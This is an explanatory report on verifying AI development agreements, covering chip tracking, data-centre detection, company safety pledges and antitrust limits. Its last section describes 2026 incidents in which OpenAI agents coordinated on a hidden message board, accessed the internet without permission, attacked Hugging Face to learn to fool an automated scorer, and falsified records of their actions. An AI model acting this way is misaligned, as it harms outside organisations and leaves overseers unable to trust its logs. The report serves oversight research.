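The design aims to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the building unnoticed, and it assumes that inspectors have closed every other route by which information could get out. It would not directly prevent a developer from running forbidden work inside. It also does not limit hidden messages coming in, judge whether declared work obeys the rules, or find undeclared data centres.

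The largest remaining gap comes from the AI models themselves. A model may give slightly different answers when it repeats the same work, so a replay has to tolerate small differences, which can hide information. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues calculated, 40 megabits per second could leave a cluster of 200,000 chips this way, enough to transmit a very large model within three days. Other researchers have made outputs repeat exactly under fixed conditions, and the gap would shrink if developers adopted their methods.

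### How ready the tools for declared sites are

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they were to use. Some appear in more than one category because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing and usage records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection |
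| Near term: needs engineering but no new research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, chip records that would withstand attack by a state |
| Speculative | Requiring several governments' cryptographic approval before a large run can start |

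The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are mostly in the lower half. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Tools that look ready may work only on users who cooperate. For example, software can identify AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

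The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful in July 2025. States could not yet verify compliance with data-centre rules, and its forecast for when they could allowed five years of serious effort. It thought focused teams might develop and install hardware outside the chip in as little as several months, and it expressed "cautious optimism" that at least one of its two approaches would work.

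These views differ partly because they concern different equipment. Ansari's long timelines apply to new features inside chips, which the Initiative also expects to be slow and difficult. The sources disagree more sharply about the confidential computing features that already exist. The Initiative thinks they could be put to use quickly, whereas Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Ansari adds that the versions he reviewed could not yet protect work spread over several chips, although the largest training runs use thousands. Until engineers solve both problems, the network approach looks more promising, although it has less hardware in service.

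Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research and construction have progressed substantially. This is compatible with the Initiative's forecast, which depends on governments making a serious effort. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

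States may not need perfect hardware. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors apply to their seals, which must show evidence of tampering even if they cannot prevent it. A government with advanced laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but defeating it on thousands, one at a time, would be prohibitively expensive.

### What inspectors at declared sites still take on faith

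A weakness introduced during design or manufacture is harder to deal with, because it could affect every chip in a production run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that inspectors cannot verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to check chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own gateway does not rely on a processor that both sides trust, but the AI chips behind it could still have such a weakness. American inspectors checking Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, or Chinese inspectors checking American chips in an American one, would have to accept some risk that the chips do not behave as documented.

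Both sides would also have to trust that the building is physically isolated, since a single unmonitored connection could let data bypass the gateway. They would have to trust the neutral data centre's guards, location and staff as well. Much of this resembles the trust a company places in its own data centre, except that the other party is a rival government.

### Counting and locating chips

None of this equipment helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into those that prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, those that ensure newly made chips go to monitored sites, and those that look for existing chips that are already hidden. The proposals concentrated on monitored chips. They argue that the search for hidden chips will be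 the first of the three to fail as dangerous work comes to need less compute.

The search for hidden clusters can begin with chip sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

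Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that held only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones and used public sources alone.

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient today, and note that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. He considers a chip registry achievable in the near term and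 says customs data could be analysed now. Unusual trade flows in that data can point to countries that smugglers route chips through.

States could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a coded message, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Inspectors would have reason to ask about any registered chip that stopped replying, but the method would not help them find unregistered chips.

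### Looking for hidden data centres

Outsiders can search for buildings as well as chips. How useful this is depends on how large a hidden data centre would have to be to break the agreement, which in turn depends on the limit the agreement sets. Of the eight proposals surveyed by Koopmanschap and Barten, four set strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

The table combines their description of what observers might see with simple arithmetic. It gives facility size in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The times assume that each unit performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without interruption, so real training would take perhaps two or three times as long.

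| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What is visible if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 12 days | 3 hours | Very large cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 116 days | 28 hours | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3 years | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
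| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 32 years | 116 days | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can find most of the facilities that could break a limit of 10²⁶ within a year. If the limit were 10²⁴, even the container-sized facility could break it in that time. A stricter agreement might prevent more of the dangerous training if everyone complied, but its members could verify less of that compliance.

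The estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open study. Software in that study recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

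Electricity records have similar limits. Large AI facilities draw a lot of power at a steady rate, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Worldwide, there may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake ordinary computing for AI training. Without an error rate, a government could not know how many innocent sites its inspectors would have to visit for each guilty one. It would also usually need the other state's cooperation to see the records.

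Physical inspection could settle many of these doubts, and Ansari rates it as deployable now, but it is labour-intensive and inspectors need to know where to go. A treaty could give them a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains such a right, but no member has ever used it, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

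People may therefore be the best source of leads. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He points to an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the money regulators collect. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

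Such offers might work well against a project that employs thousands of people, but they would be less reliable against a small, carefully chosen team. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years before a defector exposed it.

### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. A limit on training size therefore becomes weaker over time even if everyone obeys it, and some proposals would restrict research as well. Scher examined how states could verify such restrictions, using a draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 as his model. He did not try to decide which research to ban.

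He describes 28 mechanisms. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organisations such as AI companies, five at the use of declared chips, and three at preventing dangerous systems and knowledge from spreading. (He notes that five of the 28, including training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.)

At a declared company, AI systems could screen code and experiment records for forbidden work and alert human inspectors only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also work at the company permanently, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could register controlled projects in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for cheats to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

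One of Scher's more promising ideas is to use inspections of declared data centres to help detect hidden laboratories. A secret team that discovers a better training method may want a large cluster to use it fully. If inspectors review the code of all large training runs there, they could notice an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. The team could avoid the review by using only hidden chips, but the number it had would then limit its models.

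Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain. Scher treats an unexplained jump in ability as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating. Researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and some models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The main obstacle is that early research requires little equipment. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had arrived at about half of the new methods behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

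The problem is less hopeless because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. People with the right skills are also scarce. Scher estimates that the relevant researchers might number in the tens of thousands, or perhaps only a few thousand. He guesses that making the work illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls that figure speculative.

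Neither constraint is certain to last. AI companies are trying to automate research, and a capable AI system, unlike a scarce human expert, can be copied. If AI systems take over most of the work, a covert project will need chips and a copy of a suitable model, but few people who might reveal the project.

Scher says that states could start using whistleblower schemes, interviews, conventional intelligence and signed statements by staff without much preparation, whereas most methods of checking what chips are doing need substantial development first. Even the available methods carry a risk that power meters do not, because governments could use monitoring of researchers, searches and reviews before publication to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify research limits overall.

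### What the search leaves on faith

No study claims that a state could prove its rival has no hidden data centres. With present methods, a state might become fairly confident that its rival has no undeclared facility with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It would have much less reason to rule out a facility with 20,000 chips, and almost no reason to rule out a research group with eight.

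Distributed training would make hidden AI projects harder to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pessimistically assumed, a large hidden project would not need to be housed in one large building.

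As algorithms improve, states must take more on trust each year. Suppose the compute needed to train a dangerous model halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, so a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents could train it in less than four days instead of four months. Negotiators could lower the limit to match, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

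Baker and colleagues accept that states probably cannot block any given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to supervise the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. On that view, a state can tolerate the possibility that its rival has a hidden laboratory, as long as it believes that anything built there would arrive too late or be too weak to overcome those defences.

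## What AI companies have promised one another, and how the promises held

Engineers have not yet built most of the equipment for checking a rival's chips, so when AI companies promise one another restraint, they mostly have to trust each other.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known promise is in OpenAI's Charter of 2018, when OpenAI was a young non-profit laboratory. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project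 would succeed within two years.

This promise depends almost entirely on trust that a rival shares OpenAI's goals. OpenAI would have to believe that the rival wanted a good outcome, took safety seriously, was ahead, and would probably succeed soon. Released models and chip purchases offer some evidence about who is ahead, but the Charter contains no test of a rival's values. If the rival turned out to be careless, OpenAI couldn't take back the methods it had shared.

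The Charter names no arbiter, so OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and the rival has no right to demand help. Managers who wanted to keep competing could sincerely put the rival's chance of success at 45%, or find fault with its values. The clause also does not apply while OpenAI believes it is in the lead. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a more general problem, in which each developer may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

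OpenAI has nevertheless cited the clause as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the clause still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside. Instead, *Our principles* anticipates periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This commits OpenAI to less, because it has no trigger and does not require OpenAI to stop competing. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI promises in the new document to be open about when and why its principles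 change, so a competitor could reasonably ask which document applies.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Keeping this promise did not require Anthropic to judge anyone else's values. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

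If testing showed that a new model needed safeguards Anthropic had not finished, the company would have stopped under the old rule. Under the new rule, it would first consider how far ahead of its rivals it was, and might pause with a nine-month lead but continue with a six-week one. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking more precautions the further ahead it is. Pressure to skip precautions is greatest when the race is close, which is when the new rule permits Anthropic to continue.

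In a June 2026 essay that Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute argued that a unilateral pause would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. This is a serious argument, but any developer that considers itself careful can use it to justify continuing.

Competitors could never fully check the old pledge either, because Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. But employees and journalists could hold the company to a published rule that did not depend on anyone's estimate of a lead. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would recognise that point and then act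 on it.

Anthropic also made a new conditional promise in the June essay. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody can yet meet these conditions, so the promise does not currently require Anthropic to do anything. But it shows rivals and governments what they would have to build to hold the company to it.

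In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead uses the episode to explain why verification matters, arguing that no developer could be confident the others would follow. This lack of confidence is probably only part of the reason. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. At least one leading developer was therefore unconvinced that a pause was worthwhile, and inspections would not have changed that.

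### The calls to slow down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, linking to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He wanted companies to continue training new models but slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

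Amodei's plan depends on verification from the start. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, and he expects that to go better with evaluators in place. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

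The essay suggests several kinds of limit for the second step, and some would be much easier to check than others. One is a checkpoint based on what a model can do. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met specified safety standards before developing or deploying it further. An evaluator with access to the model could test both its capabilities and its safety, if the companies agreed on the tests and trusted the results. Companies could also agree to limit training inputs such as compute, which inspectors can count.

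A limit on how fast AI improves itself is harder to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to Amodei's comparison with the SALT agreements because satellites could count the missiles they limited, while nobody outside a data centre can measure a rate of self-improvement. The column compares the problem with that of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The objection is strongest for agreements between rival states. An evaluator inside a company could read its code and experiment records, although Amodei concedes that limits on ingredients may be "gameable".

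Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies that did only that could still race to build better models for internal use, and outsiders would see less of the race.

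Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models. In his view, each company can look after its own safety. But one company's voluntary delay gives competitors no assurance about its next model.

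Critics doubted Amodei's motives as well as his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow equally, the leader stays ahead, so the call was only weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

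### Testing each other's models

Competitors have checked one another directly at least once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and published the results that August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Each company gave the other access through the same kind of interface that software developers use, and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

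Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both general-purpose models, were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, and that every model except OpenAI's o3 tended somewhat to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more false statements.

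Both companies published some findings unfavourable to their own models, which is modest evidence of honesty. The exercise also showed that rivals can test each other's products without access to the model files. But it covered only models that customers could already use. Neither company learned from it what the other was training, how much compute that took, or whether the other would delay a dangerous model, which are the facts that a promise about pace concerns.

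Information sharing is more routine. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A company gives up little by warning its competitors about a new way of attacking their models, particularly if it expects warnings in return, so sharing needs only modest trust in a rival's goals. But the other members usually cannot tell whether a company has reported everything it found.

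American authorities have been fairly relaxed about such exchanges. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes their 2014 statement that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. It contrasts this with sharing information about prices, output or strategic plans. A warning about an attack falls into the first category, but a discussion of when each company will release its next model may fall into the second.

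### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms under the *rule of reason*. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety defence would be uncertain even under the rule of reason, because the Supreme Court ruled against the engineers who made one.

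The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The table compares three versions of the scheme, showing how much legal risk Felstead sees in each and what rivals could rely on.

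| Version | Competition-law risk | What rivals could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Its goals and its concern for its reputation |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output | The auditor's findings and the contracts |
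| Developers formally promise one another to pause | High, with a risk that a court finds it illegal per se | Mutual commitments, with whatever checks and penalties they include |

A pause would be more reliable with verification, duties to notify and penalties for defecting, but these terms would also help a court establish that competitors had made an agreement. Competition law thus pushes companies towards a pause without them, in which each company depends most on the others' goals. Even if a pause would eventually survive in court, a company's lawyers might advise against it because the company could first face years of litigation, including separate suits by customers and state governments, and the risk of damages set at three times the harm.

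AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for both regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use them to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that pacing AI development would produce a cartel of established companies, and that newcomers would be least able to afford to comply with the rules.

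Others think the companies need less help than they claim. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of competition enforcement at the Justice Department, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now has that job, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Miller also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. These views are compatible with Felstead's because they mostly concern general safety work, which is much less risky than an agreement that everyone will delay training for six months. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that jointly invest in safety research while setting their own timetables from companies that agree to slow down together.

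A law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to set the pace. Felstead thought in June that such a law was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

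### What companies did when restraint was costly

At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) described in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, how Anthropic had restrained itself without depending on its rivals to do the same. The company had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

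A six-week delay matters in a close race. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company three months ahead would give up almost half its lead. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by about 27% in six weeks. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's goals than the September essay was. It is not conclusive, because better security also protects a valuable model from thieves, and a company preparing to sell shares may gain from looking careful.

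Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much caution a company thinks it can exercise alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's rule is experimental, but it is what one would expect from a company that wants more caution than it will risk unless its rivals do the same.

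*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. OpenAI's pauses in the summer followed the attack on Hugging Face, so fear of another accident, rather than concern for a common goal, could explain them. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, but outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's word.

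Google did not noticeably slow its releases, even though Hassabis had endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not agreed to any limit, so these releases broke no promise, but they show that a competitor can infer little from an endorsement.

In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI. By Desmarais's account, the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models. Anthropic accepted a large loss for something it valued, but OpenAI took advantage by signing its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

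Rivals copy one another's safety practices when they have a commercial reason to. Amodei says he asks recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that the companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If the mechanism works, competition for staff spreads safety practices without requiring the companies to share goals or trust each other.

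Professed goals have sometimes led a company to accept a loss on its own, such as weeks of training time or a government customer. No leading developer is publicly known to have given up its position because it trusted a rival's goals, which is what OpenAI promised to do in 2018. Anthropic's original pause pledge came closer to an unconditional sacrifice, but the company withdrew it, citing the risk of falling behind less cautious developers. On this record, a competitor can reasonably expect some voluntary caution from a rival, but would be unwise to count on it when caution would mean the rival losing its lead.

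## What the incidents of 2026 showed about companies' own reports

A developer can break a promise without knowing it. An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or software that runs code. In 2026, agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, and the agents' developers found out days, weeks or months later. Rivals and governments had to rely on someone noticing the break-ins and then telling them.

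| Case | When agents gained access | When the developer found out | When outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, which did not know the source; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Between April and July | In a review begun after 21 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI's agents) | 18 June | August | 10 September, when OpenAI notified the government |

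Google confirmed another incident after press reports.

### How OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

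The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

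The two companies' records match, which is better evidence than either company's statement alone. Hugging Face could show that the attack had happened, but it needed OpenAI's records to trace the source. Hugging Face's technical account appeared on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that this account supported OpenAI's claim that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to do damage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it also included code and system evidence, while OpenAI's report was almost all text and omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

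People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, a new investigation found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

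Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's handling of the signs as a failure to notice some and act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not at the time recognise the significance of the agents' messages to one another. One team at OpenAI could know something that the people in charge did not, a possibility that formal models leave out because they treat a company as a single actor.

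### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine researchers and examined about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

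The investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete record. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second visit they had about 285, but their analysis suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a much larger set.

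To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 5% of all the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs less than 4% of the time, so the investigators had good reason to think that few agents were missing. They could run this test only because they had a second record, the message board, to compare with the transcripts. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must decide whether a state has declared all its sites.

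Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

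The investigators' evidence includes the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 of them. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts to be the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are broadly right, a developer that protected only its answer keys would leave a major cause of the attack in place.

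The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, easily spotted tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. This matters for any agreement that relies on a developer's logs, because an honest developer could unknowingly hand over a false record.

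METR has listed what outside researchers would need to investigate such incidents thoroughly. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of message-board activity |
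| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use the internal model either, because it had locked the model away after the attack. But OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the agents' later break-ins to the company's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

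Outsiders therefore have to rely more on companies' own claims about those subjects. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. But OpenAI chose those advisers, and METR and Redwood did not examine the claim about monitoring.

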